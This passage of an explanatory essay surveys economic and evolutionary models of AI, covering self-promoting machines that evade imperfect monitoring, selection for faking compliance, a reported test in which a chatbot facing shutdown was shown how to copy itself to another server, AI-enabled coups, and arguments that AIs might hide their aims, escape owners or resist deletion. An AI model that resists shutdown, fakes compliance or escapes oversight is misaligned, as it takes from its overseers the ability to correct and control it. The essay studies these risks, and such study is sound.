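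The market can contain a few newly introduced machines with $h=1.05$ if every buyer can read the code. If buyers pay nothing for machines of this type, a firm that already has one can give it a unit of electricity, which costs 1 at equilibrium prices, and get back 1.05 unsaleable machines and 0.95 units of consumer goods. Running the machine loses the firm 0.05, so the firm leaves it unplugged and the lineage dies out. An ordinary machine produces one new machine and one unit of goods, worth 2 in total, so the firm breaks even after paying 1 for the machine and 1 for electricity. Ely and Szentes prove that prices like these keep the efficient outcome stable. Transparency alone is not enough, because the faster copiers would still spread if buyers could tell the machines apart but paid the same for both.

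At the other extreme, buyers cannot tell machines apart. Every machine then sells for the same price and gets the same electricity, so the $h=1.05$ machines leave 1.05 copies for every copy the others leave. The only stable outcome is the one with 300 machines, where each gets a third of a unit of electricity, just enough to make one replacement. These machines have such a high $h$ that they would not make consumer goods however much electricity they got.

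### Why small deviations escape

Most real cases lie between these extremes, because buyers know something about a machine's record. Ely and Szentes therefore let buyers see a noisy signal of how many machines the seller's machine produced. Suppose the error is at most 0.1 in either direction and large errors are rarer than small ones. An ordinary machine makes one copy, so its signal falls between 0.9 and 1.1. Suppose also that buyers are as harsh as possible and destroy all the offspring of any machine with a signal above 1.1.

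A machine with $h=1+\varepsilon$ makes $\varepsilon$ more copies than an ordinary one. It gives itself away only if the error falls in the top $\varepsilon$ of its range. If the probability of an error declines in a straight line from the middle of the range to zero at either end, the chance of this is $50\varepsilon^2$. The lineage grows each generation by a factor of at least

$$(1+\varepsilon)(1-50\varepsilon^2).$$

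This is 0.92 with $\varepsilon=0.05$, so the lineage shrinks, but 1.005 with $\varepsilon=0.01$, so the lineage spreads. The gain from a small deviation is proportional to $\varepsilon$, while the penalty is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, so the penalty shrinks much faster as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

The general version uses $a$ for the largest possible error and $G(x)$ for the probability that the error is no more than $x$. The growth factor is then at least

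$$h\,G(1+a-h),$$

which equals 1 at $h=1$ and rises as $h$ increases slightly. Some slightly self-promoting machine can therefore always invade the efficient economy, however accurate the signal. Ely and Szentes conclude that under anything short of perfect transparency, the only stable outcome is the one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

The theorem depends heavily on several assumptions. One is that the probability of an error falls to zero towards the edge of the range. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, the chance of detection would be $5\varepsilon$ rather than $50\varepsilon^2$, the penalty would exceed the gain, and the slightly self-promoting machine would die out. Another is that buyers judge each machine by a single reading. If they knew which machines shared the same code, they could average the readings from 10,000 of them,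 and a 1% excess would be obvious. AI models come in named versions, which would help, but a model that changed unnoticed within a version would keep the old label.

The model also has no way for anyone to repair the code or for firms to agree to ban a type of machine. The fixed electricity supply matters too, because if firms could have as much electricity as they wanted at no extra cost, ordinary machines could keep making the same goods while the faster copiers multiplied elsewhere.

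Better monitoring also slows the spread of self-promoting machines. The theorem doesn't capture this because it concerns where the economy can settle, not how fast it gets there. Under the harsh rule above, a variant with $\varepsilon=0.01$ needs about 140 generations to double relative to ordinary machines. If the largest error falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the fastest-spreading variant that can get past the monitoring needs about 14,000. Milder buyers would let it spread faster. Still, an owner who cannot stop self-promoting machines forever may be able to delay them for a very long time.

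### Dogs and wolves

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish AI follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people choose which dogs reproduce and often kill or sterilise aggressive ones. Boudry and Friederich argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. By this criterion AI systems are still domesticated, because developers decide which systems to train, release and withdraw. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. They expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of selfishness.

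They criticise Hendrycks for setting aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection, which he says has little theoretical importance. Evolution happens under either kind of selection, but the kind greatly affects what evolves. AI development also differs from evolution in the wild because developers borrow ideas from competitors, which mixes lineages, and redesign systems in large steps. Both practices make it less likely that a trait will build up through many small, inherited changes.

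Boudry and Friederich argue that market competition need not alter this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators enforce standards. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, although critics once predicted that competition would erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domesticated AI is necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal, just as people breed dogs to fight.

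Hendrycks's earlier paper suggests an answer. Companies do choose, but competition limits their choices. A breeder of gentle dogs loses little if a neighbour breeds fierce ones, whereas a company whose agent always obeys the law may lose customers to a rival whose agent obeys it only when someone is watching. The airline comparison works best when everyone can see the harm and it falls on the buyer, as a crash does on passengers. But a company whose agent misleads other people's customers may never find out, or may find out and welcome the profit.

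Hendrycks also points out that people can only select for what they observe, so a system that merely appears useful may spread as well as one that is useful. Boudry and Friederich reply to a similar worry by noting that breeders improved crops and animals for centuries without understanding genetics. However, breeders did this mostly by choosing traits they could see. Ely and Szentes describe domestication by owners who observe their machines imperfectly. Firms choose every machine they buy and control its electricity, but the self-promoting machines still spread.

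Boudry and Friederich also respond to the worry that AI systems might hide selfish aims from their developers. They argue that a system that does this on purpose is already selfish, so the deception cannot explain how the selfishness arose. For selection to explain it, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without the developers responding, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that. Ely and Szentes's model provides one, because in it the slight deviations are the ones that escape. But slight deviations also spread most slowly, which gives developers more chances to notice them.

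How good would the weeding have to be? Take the variant that leaves 5% more copies, and suppose that developers find and remove a fraction $u$ of its copies in each generation while leaving the original alone. The variant loses ground if

$$1.05(1-u)<1,$$

which is true when $u$ is more than about 4.8%. So developers do not have to be anywhere near perfect. If the variant had a 50% advantage, they would need to remove a third of its copies every generation. The comparison with dog breeding is therefore most reassuring when the advantage of self-promotion is small, people can detect it, and they keep looking.

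Boudry and Friederich agree that Hendrycks's conclusion could well hold if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money. They call this complete loss of human control over reproduction "going feral", as when domestic animals escape and choose their own mates. The self-funding agents described earlier would be a step in that direction if they kept their earnings and spent them on copies of themselves. Even if systems went feral, Boudry and Friederich say, sufficiently intelligent ones might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. This would make the process less Darwinian, but people would no longer decide what to select for.

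### Alignment as insurance

Butler's conjecture falls between these positions. AI systems might depend on people for some of what they need, without being fully domesticated or feral. Lo and Zhao ask when such dependence would lead selection to favour AI that helps people.

The unit is an AI instance, a fixed amount of compute that can run one copy of a reference model. An *aligned* instance spends a fraction $c$ of its resources on a service to people in general, while a self-directed instance spends everything on making more instances. The inherited trait is the share of a lineage's instances that act in the aligned way. In normal times, self-directed instances multiply faster. Making people healthier or richer doesn't help aligned lineages keep up, because self-directed lineages can also benefit without spending resources on the service. Aligned lineages can keep up only if something rewards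 them specifically for helping.

According to Lo and Zhao, that reward comes from shared failures. Copies of a model have the same weights and often the same infrastructure, so a single fault, power shortage or shutdown can affect all of them at once. This happens with probability $p$ in each cycle. People then restore some of the instances and try to choose the aligned ones. They restore an aligned instance with probability $s$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$, so $s$ measures how accurately they choose. The lineage may also be able to restore itself without people, and $k$ is its capacity to do so divided by the human capacity.

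To see how this works, let a failure occur in 5% of cycles ($p=0.05$), let alignment cost a tenth of an instance's resources ($c=0.1$), let people target their help with 95% accuracy ($s=0.95$), and let the lineage's own restoration capacity be a tenth of the human one ($k=0.1$). A self-directed instance leaves 1.5 successors in a normal cycle. Restoration by people adds one successor and the lineage's own efforts add 0.1. (These values are for illustration and are not estimates.)

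| Average successors per instance | After a failure (5% of cycles) | In a normal cycle (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| Self-directed | 0.15 | 1.50 |

Self-directed instances average 1.43 successors, against 1.34 for aligned ones. But growth compounds from cycle to cycle, so a lineage that loses 85% of its instances in one failure takes a long time to recover. Over many cycles, a wholly self-directed lineage grows by about 33.7% per cycle and a wholly aligned one by 33.3%, while a lineage in which about a third of the instances are aligned grows by 36.8%. Starting from equal numbers, the mixed lineage would typically outnumber the wholly self-directed one by nearly ten to one after 100 cycles. Including some aligned instances slows growth in ordinary cycles but reduces the lineage's losses when a failure occurs.

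Lo and Zhao's formula for the aligned share that grows fastest, when people provide restoration but no other rewards, is

$$f^{*}=\frac{p}{c}-(1-p)\frac{1-s}{2s-1}-(1-p)\frac{k}{2s-1},$$

with any result below 0 counted as 0 and any result above 1 counted as 1. The first term is the value of the insurance, which is higher when failures are common and alignment is cheap. The next term is the loss from help that goes to self-directed instances by mistake. The last is the loss from the lineage's ability to restore itself, which makes human help less valuable. In the example,

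$$f^{*}=0.5-0.053-0.106\approx 0.34.$$

Some alignment survives only if people target their help accurately enough and the lineage is not too autonomous. The minimum accuracy and the maximum autonomy are

$$s_{\min}=\frac{(1-p)c(1+k)+p}{(1-p)c+2p},\qquad k_{\max}=\frac{(2s-1)p}{(1-p)c}-(1-s).$$

In the example, people must be more than 79% accurate. Guessing would give 50%, so this standard is demanding but possible to meet. At the given accuracy of 95%, alignment disappears if the lineage's capacity to restore itself reaches 42% of the human capacity, so selection can stop favouring help for people before the lineage is fully independent of them.

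The insurance also works only if copies in the same lineage behave differently. If they all acted alike in a given cycle, no lineage could combine the benefits of the two rows in the table, and complete self-direction would be the best choice, by 33.7% to 33.3%. The assumption that copies behave differently is questionable for copies of one model, which may respond to the same situation in the same way.

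### When surviving alignment is too little

A lineage does not become helpful enough for people just because some helpfulness improves its growth. Lo and Zhao add a human population that grows at a rate $\gamma_H$ without AI. Aligned activity raises that rate in proportion to $\beta_+$ and self-directed activity lowers it in proportion to $\beta_-$. The effect increases as AI instances become more numerous relative to people, up to a limit $\Lambda_\infty$. People survive in the long run if the aligned share is above

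$$f_{\text{req}}=\frac{\beta_- - \gamma_H/\Lambda_\infty}{\beta_+ + \beta_-}.$$

Let help and harm be equally strong, with $\beta_+=\beta_-=1$, and let $\gamma_H=0.1$ and $\Lambda_\infty=0.5$. The required share is then

$$\frac{1-0.2}{2}=0.4.$$

Selection favours a share of only 0.34. Once AI instances vastly outnumber people, the human growth rate is

$$0.1+0.5\,(0.34-0.66)\approx -0.06$$

per human generation, so the population halves in about 12 generations. About a third of AI activity still helps people throughout. This outcome requires AI to outgrow people even without human help, which it does easily in the example if there are 50 AI cycles in a human generation.

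| | For some alignment to survive | For people to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of human targeting, if the lineage's own restoration capacity is 10% of the human one | above 79% | above 99.6% |
| The lineage's own restoration capacity relative to the human one, if people are 95% accurate | below 42% | below 4.5% |

Alignment can also decline without any change in the technology. If a fixed number of human engineers do the restoring, each AI instance gets less help as the instances multiply. In the example, alignment would disappear once there were a little over four times as many instances. People may also stop targeting their help, because checking how AI systems behave takes effort and everyone benefits from the result, including people who don't do the checking. And if a lineage can spend resources on its own backups, selection favours whichever brings more restoration per unit, alignment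 or backups. In the example, each unit spent on alignment brings 9 units of restoration from people. Once a unit spent on backups brings more than that, alignment drops abruptly to zero.

Butler's conjecture holds in a limited form. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI lineages that cannot restore themselves at all cannot drive the human population to zero. As the human population declines, AI systems get less help after each failure, so their population falls too. This protection comes from AI's dependence on people rather than from kindness, and it does not guarantee that people prosper. In one simulation, the human population declined, AI collapsed, the human population recovered, and AI began to grow again.

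Lo and Zhao also model the weeding that Boudry and Friederich have in mind, with people restricting the copying of instances they judge to be self-directed. If those judgements are wrong 10% of the time, harsher restrictions are not always better. In their example, genuine compliance reduces an instance's growth by 10%, while faking compliance reduces it by 15% but avoids the restrictions entirely. Selection favours genuine compliance when the restrictions cut a suspect instance's growth by 30%, but favours faking when they cut it by 90%, because compliant instances that are misjudged then lose most of their growth. This can happen without any instance planning to deceive people, as long as some variant fakes compliance and its copies inherit the behaviour.

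The gloomier results depend on the assumption that self-directed AI harms human population growth. Lo and Zhao represent this harm with $\beta_-$ and acknowledge that they do not derive it from production, consumption or the allocation of resources. Their model can therefore explain how self-directed AI becomes common, but not whether people would then lack resources. That depends on what is scarce and who owns it, which Korinek models. The parameters are hard to estimate, and Lo and Zhao present the thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

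They also assume in most of their results that AI lineages already have the aligned share at which they grow fastest. When they simulated what happens after people give up control of AI copying, with 50 AI cycles per human generation, the population typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles to approach that share. That is roughly 12 to 45 human generations, long enough for people to change which systems they restore and reward, unless the cycles become much shorter.

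## The view that the needs of AI are its owners' needs

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that AI can serve whatever goals people set because it never went through natural selection. Animals try to stay alive because ancestors that didn't try left few descendants. Their intelligence evolved because it helped them survive and reproduce, so people have come to expect an intelligent creature to care about its own survival. LeCun and Zador write that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance.

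If an AI's needs are its owners' needs, a data centre's demand for electricity comes entirely from people who want what it produces, and any contest over that electricity is between people. LeCun expects the same to be true of systems more intelligent than people in every domain. According to The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, he thinks people will not design AI to fight them for resources, or make survival its main goal. He compares such systems to a politician's staff, who are often cleverer than their boss but mostly don't want the job. Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, contrasts real systems with the spaceship computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which pleads for its life as an astronaut disconnects it.

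An AI's lack of a survival instinct does not answer Russell's point about the coffee robot, whose only reason to stay on is that it has a coffee to fetch. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, makes the same reply in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). The article describes a test in which researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs. They then gave it a company email saying that the company had dropped this aim and would shut the chatbot down, and explaining how it might copy itself to a new server. Hinton had concluded that chatbots want to survive as people do. When the magazine questioned this, he answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will realise it needs to survive. The test is consistent with LeCun and Zador's view, since people supplied the goal, and with Omohundro's, since the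 reason to survive followed from that goal.

So the disagreement is over whether designers can keep such subgoals in check. LeCun thinks they can, by giving future systems explicit objectives and built-in guardrails. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he compares this to making aeroplanes safe through careful engineering and regulation. But in a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasts systems that are safe by design with today's language models, which developers control by fine-tuning (further training on examples of the behaviour they want). His assurance therefore applies to systems he hopes people will build, while current agents mostly run on language models. Those models also learn from text written by humans, whose survival instinct evolved, so they may pick up something like it.

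### Conflicts between people

The economist Maximilian Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, argues that even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, the important conflicts over AI would remain, because they are between groups of people. Those who control the data, computing power, expertise and energy decide what AI systems optimise for. Kasy objects that both optimists and pessimists about AI treat its problems as conflicts between humans and machines, and describe them as problems of value alignment.

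*The Means of Prediction*, Spring Magazine's review of Kasy's book of the same name, quotes his example of the Facebook feed, where the choices of posts that make Mark Zuckerberg rich might also undermine democracy or harm teenagers' mental health. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the feed has direct alignment without social alignment. In another review of the book, also titled *The Means of Prediction*, the labour economist David Autor (2026) calls Kasy's reframing "almost self-evidently correct".

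The view that an AI's needs are its owners' needs is easier to accept for a news feed, which Facebook can change whenever it likes, than for systems that people might not be able to change. But people could lose resources to AI that serves its owners, a possibility that none of the arguments about survival drives cover.

### Wages tied to the price of compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to pay if computers could do every kind of work. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do any valuable work with some finite amount of compute. That amount may be large, so people can still have jobs. His other main premise is that the supply of compute grows without limit.

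Restrepo calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Producing energy is a likely example. He proves that AI eventually takes on every kind of bottleneck work, even if people continue to do some of it too. After that, people and compute are interchangeable in production, at a fixed rate for each skill. When all work is bottleneck work, output is

$$Y=A\Big(Q+\sum_s c_s H_s\Big).$$

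Here $Q$ is the total supply of compute, $H_s$ is the number of people with skill $s$, and $A$ is the output from one more unit of compute. The term $c_s$ is the compute needed to replace one of those people in whichever of their tasks takes the most compute. Their wage is

$$W_s=A\,c_s.$$

An employer will not pay a person more than the cost of the $c_s$ units of compute that could do the same work. Competition between employers keeps the wage from falling below that cost, since hiring the person frees that compute for other work.

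Suppose a hypothetical town has 100 households with one worker each. Replacing any worker takes 10 units of compute, and each unit produces \$4,000 of output a year. Every worker then earns \$40,000 a year, however much compute the town has.

| Compute in use | Output per year | Total wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | \$8 million | \$4 million | 50% |
| 9,000 units | \$40 million | \$4 million | 10% |
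| 99,000 units | \$400 million | \$4 million | 1% |

Nobody's pay falls as the town grows richer, but all the growth goes to whoever owns the compute.

Pay would depend on how much compute a job takes. A bookkeeper whose work takes 2 units of compute would earn \$8,000, and a plumber whose work takes 20 would earn \$80,000. If better software halved the compute needed for bookkeeping alone, bookkeepers' pay would fall by nearly half. If it halved the compute needed for every job, each unit of compute would produce twice as much, and wages would stay the same.

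Some jobs might never be automated. Restrepo suggests that the economy could keep growing without more hospitality or live performance, so people may keep doing this work. Their wages would still be limited by the cost of the compute that could replace them. If musicians cost more than that compute, for example, somebody would replace them.

Restrepo also proves, more reassuringly, that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as they did before, they would produce what they used to earn, and the rest of the economy would lose output equal to their present wages. In a competitive economy, no such move can raise total output, so their present wages must be at least as high as their old ones.

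This proof holds only if the zone needs nothing except its workers. If it also needs land or energy, it has to outbid the AI economy for them, and Restrepo accepts that the logic then fails. He thinks the possible loss is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and income from land would still rise combined, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That is true of people as a whole, but not necessarily of tenants, who own their labour but no land.

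The result is also about total wages, and some workers can lose a great deal during the transition. Pay changes gradually if automation is limited by compute, as computers take over one task after another, but it can drop suddenly if the limit is software. For example, a surgeon whose skill nobody can automate may earn far more than the compute cost of surgery, but would lose that whole premium on the day somebody worked out how to automate it.

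To estimate how soon this would matter, we can compare the computing capacity of the world's computers with that of human brains. Restrepo cites estimates of $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ calculations per second for a human brain, and a 2023 estimate of about $10^{21}$ for the world's computers, which would be enough to match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To match eight billion, compute would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million, which would take about 16 to 23 years if it doubled every year. This may overstate the time needed, since computers already do many tasks with far less computation than a brain uses.

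### Who owns the machines

Until now, people without capital have gained when others accumulated it. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel (December 2025), explains this with hammers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so extra hammers make hammers less valuable and hands more valuable. Capital's share of income in developed countries has therefore stayed between about 20% and 40%, instead of rising as capital accumulated. Once machines can do all the work without human hands, they remain useful as they multiply, and capital's share rises towards 100%. Trammell and Patel agree with Restrepo that wages might still be very high in absolute terms.

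The question then is who holds the capital. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the US it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Ownership of public companies is even more concentrated, and Trammell and Patel put its Gini coefficient well over 0.9.

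Suppose the households in the example own its compute in the proportions in which American households owned public stock in 2023. Their yearly income from it, on top of the \$40,000 wage, would be:

| Households, by wealth | Share of stock | Income each, with 9,000 units of compute | Income each, with 99,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 | 54% | \$19.4 million | \$214 million |
| Next 9 | 39% | \$1.6 million | \$17 million |
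| Next 40 | 6% | \$54,000 | \$594,000 |
| Poorest 50 | 1% | \$7,200 | \$79,200 |

The poorest half gain on average, even though they own almost nothing. But this average doesn't show how families with no shares fare, and 42% of Americans owned no stock in 2022. About half of poorer Americans' wealth is real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house is of little use for making computers or robots.

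Whether anyone goes short depends on what the richest household buys. If machines can make more of a good, the household can buy as much as it likes without leaving its neighbours with less. But it can outbid all of them for anything in fixed supply. Trammell and Patel expect the very rich to compete for the most beautiful beaches and ignore the ordinary houses around Kansas City. That is reassuring only if land and electricity, like those houses, continue to attract little competition from the very rich.

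What owners want also has no natural limit. Drago and Laine, whose argument comes next, suggest that the very rich might want to colonise Mars. A machine with no desires of its own that builds rockets for such an owner could use as much electricity as one that makes paperclips.

Ownership could also become more concentrated over time. Suppose two families start with equal capital. One earns 10% a year and reinvests all of its returns, while the other earns 8% and spends half of them. After 50 years, the first has more than 16 times as much as the second. Richer families already tend to save more and earn higher returns, partly because small investors cannot buy into fast-growing private companies. Private companies held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. In the past, rising wages gave everyone else a way to catch up.

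Trammell and Patel conclude that almost everything would eventually belong to those who start rich, save the most and take the right amount of risk. This resembles the previous section's argument about AI lineages, but applies to fortunes instead of copies. Capital grows fastest when all its income is reinvested. Trammell and Patel also expect more family trusts that stop descendants from spending the money. If an AI system managed such a trust, it would keep spending on machines after every beneficiary had lost interest. By the rough test for self-direction, that demand would then be the trust's own.

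### Rulers who no longer need workers

In the example, a government could tax the richest household and pay everyone else. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), doubt that it would have much reason to. They argue that states and companies provide for ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten their power. A state builds schools because educated workers pay more tax. Technology companies gave their programmers free meals and laundry because programmers were scarce. When the money comes from AI, those reasons weaken. Parents may still want human teachers, but neither the state nor an employer gains by paying for the school.

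Drago and Laine base this on the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine propose treating it as a warning sign that the curse is taking hold if rich countries begin to depend on taxes from AI companies about as heavily as Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil.

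However, oil money has had very different results in different places. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and one autocrat ruled each for the next four decades. Both received a little over \$8,000 per person in resource income from 1995 to 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that autocrats who feared a revolt built welfare states to prevent one. Norway, a stable democracy long before it found oil, has saved more than \$300,000 per citizen in a public fund.

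So a government that does not need its workers may still look after them if they can remove it from office, by votes or force. Drago and Laine reply that AI would weaken the threat of force too. A state with good enough surveillance could detect a revolt before it started, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat one that had begun. They think that an autocracy with such systems would succumb to the curse and that democracy is probably necessary to escape it.

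Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. As long as democracy lasts, they argue, redistribution should become easier, because a government would no longer have to let people keep what they earn to get them to work. They compare political power to physical fitness, which people once got from their jobs and now get from the gym. In the same way, a society could deliberately maintain the widely shared power that used to be a by-product of work. Their suggestion for how to do this is weaker. They point out that the ability to do great damage, for example with engineered viruses, may spread even as workers become unnecessary. A reader objects in a comment under the essay that viruses endanger people more than they endanger a state that runs on machines, and that such a state would then have a reason to want fewer people at large.

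### Taking power with obedient machines

A ruler might also stop needing the people who enforce his orders. Tom Davidson and colleagues warn in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a small group could use AI to seize power. Coups have always depended on many people's cooperation. Suppose a plot needs 100 officers and officials, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing or of warning somebody. The chance that all of them go along with it is

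$$0.95^{100}\approx 0.6\%.$$

If obedient AI systems do the work of 90 of them, only ten people have to agree, and the chance is

$$0.95^{10}\approx 60\%.$$

Real officers do not decide independently, and many coups have succeeded because soldiers waited to see which side would win. But plotters who need fewer people's consent can be stopped by fewer people.

This makes LeCun's comparison with a politician's staff less reassuring. Human staff can resign, leak documents or refuse illegal orders. A system that never did any of this would be perfectly aligned with the politician, which would make it more useful in a coup. A system that refused to help would not be aligned with the plotter, but it might be aligned with the law or the public. Research that makes AI systems more obedient to whoever operates them could therefore increase this danger, unless researchers also work out which orders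 the systems should refuse.

In all these cases, people lose resources because the machines are successfully aligned with their owners, such as the town's richest household or the autocrat.

### Whether owners stay in control

The weakest point in this view is its assumption that the owners remain in charge. One commenter on the online post of *AI-enabled coups* says that a successful AI-enabled coup would be evidence that alignment works, since the AI systems would have taken over a country and handed it to the person who asked for it. But the commenter also thinks that an attempt would make it much easier for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. The plotter has to trust the systems to carry out the takeover and cannot easily use other people to keep them in check while they do it. A plan that begins under an owner's direction could therefore end with nobody in charge of the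 systems.

Owners could also lose control without a coup. The reader who criticised Trammell and Patel on viruses thinks that AI systems, rather than the heirs of today's rich, will probably end up owning most capital. The reader argues that fast technological change creates new kinds of capital, and that AI systems will know better than their human clients which kinds will be valuable. This is close to the worry about gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as they hand over more decisions.

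Small losses would be enough. If the systems that managed a family's fortune diverted 1% of it each year into holdings the family could not reach, then after a century the family would have only

$$0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$$

of what it would otherwise have had. The family would have every reason to look for the missing money, and more means to do so than most people. In Ely and Szentes's model, however, firms have the same motive and self-promoting machines still spread, because the firms cannot see small deviations. The claim that conflicts over AI are between people is therefore a claim about how well owners can monitor their machines, and calling the machines property does not make it true.

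If owners do stay in control, the economists would reduce the inequality by spreading ownership. With 99,000 units of compute, equal shares would give every household in the example \$3.96 million a year on top of its wage, without changing the machines or the work they do. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income out of the gains, or treating compute as a public resource, as some countries treat land or oil. Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, although they expect owners to avoid it by moving new investment abroad unless countries act together.

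Kasy proposes giving everyone whom an AI system affects a say in its objectives, because dividends alone would not change what the system does. A teenager with an equal share in Facebook would still see the same feed. Paying dividends and giving people a say both require a government that can still tell the owners what to do. That ability is harder to count on once the owners have obedient machines to do the work of the government's police and soldiers.

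## The view that people and self-directed AI systems could share an economy

Matthew Barnett argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that people might still do well by trading with AI systems that escaped their owners' direction. He expects AI agents with plans and goals of their own to arrive before any AI system is strong enough to seize power. Such an agent would be in a desperate position, because its operator could alter or delete it at any time. It would have reason to hide its aims, copy itself out of the operator's reach, or ask for legal freedom. Barnett thinks people should consider granting some of that freedom, including the rights to own property, make contracts and bring legal claims.

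Barnett applies this to a version of Bostrom's paperclip maximiser with roughly human abilities. If it steals, it may be switched off and make no more paperclips, so it does better by earning money and buying paperclips openly, provided it can own property. Barnett still wants to keep the technical measures that control AI systems. He also thinks that giving AI systems freedom would have little downside if alignment turned out to be easy, since an AI aligned with certain people could give them its earnings.

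Barnett expects a large AI population to bring more inventions, larger markets and more trade, making the people already there much richer even as their share of total wealth shrinks. Suppose people own 95 of the world's 100 units of wealth. If the total grows to 10,000 and their share falls to 5%, they own 500 units, more than five times what they had. Barnett bases this on standard growth economics, in which a growing population usually benefits those already there, "especially those who own capital". Many Americans own no stock, and people without capital would have to gain through wages or through a government that shares the proceeds.

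### Why each side might strike first

Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, work out the legal side of this argument in more detail in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. An owner whose system shares 40% of their goals would rather have one that shares 80%, and may delete the first to make room for the second. The first system therefore has reason to resist. Since the police and the courts would back the owner, it also has reason to act against people in general.

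Salib and Goldstein treat this as a game between two players, humans and AIs. Each can attack the other or leave it alone. Attacks by humans include shutting AIs down or retraining them, and attacks by AIs include anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. The payoffs are in arbitrary units, and only their order matters.

| What the two sides do | Payoffs under present law | Payoffs if AI systems have property and contract rights |
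|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each, from repeated trade |

Under present law, each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. If the other side attacks, attacking brings 1,000 instead of 0, and if it doesn't, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a standard problem in game theory.

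A treaty not to attack each other would not help, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small bargains. An AI might design a vaccine in return for compute, and either party could sue if the other failed to deliver. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking at the start.

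Salib and Goldstein give later gains the same weight as earlier ones, and say that discounting them would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is true only if the discounting is mild. Suppose each trade has a 0.1% chance of being the last, perhaps because the AI might no longer need anything from people. The expected total is then

$$\frac{3}{0.001}=3{,}000,$$

and no number of further trades brings it up to 5,000. For peace to pay, the chance of ending has to be below 0.06% per trade. The argument therefore needs trade to be valuable and likely to last, as well as possible.

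Salib and Goldstein point out that the better payoffs do not guarantee peace, because the new game is a *stag hunt*, in which each side wants to cooperate only if it expects the other to. The more trade is worth, the less trust this takes. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, cooperating is the better choice only when the other side is more than 50% likely to cooperate too. If it is worth 10,000, a little over 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak and people could force them to work. Giving up that power would be a sacrifice, which would make people's peaceful intentions easier to believe.

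They are much less hopeful about a bare right not to be shut down. Such a right takes something from people and gives it to AI systems, so people would be tempted to withdraw it later. It also works only with certain payoffs. With the numbers in the table, people could give up 1,500 of the 5,000 they get by dominating an AI that does not fight back. The AI would then do better by obeying than by rebelling, and people would still have 3,500, more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. But if dominating the AI brought people only 3,999, no such transfer would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, which would leave people with less than 3,000.

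The evidence that trade prevents violence comes from relations between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But major trading partners have still gone to war, as Britain and Germany did in 1914. Salib and Goldstein themselves give the First World War as a possible example of a war that started because one side feared the other's growing power, and people have the same reason to fear an AI that gets better every year.

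### Making an AI answerable through what it needs

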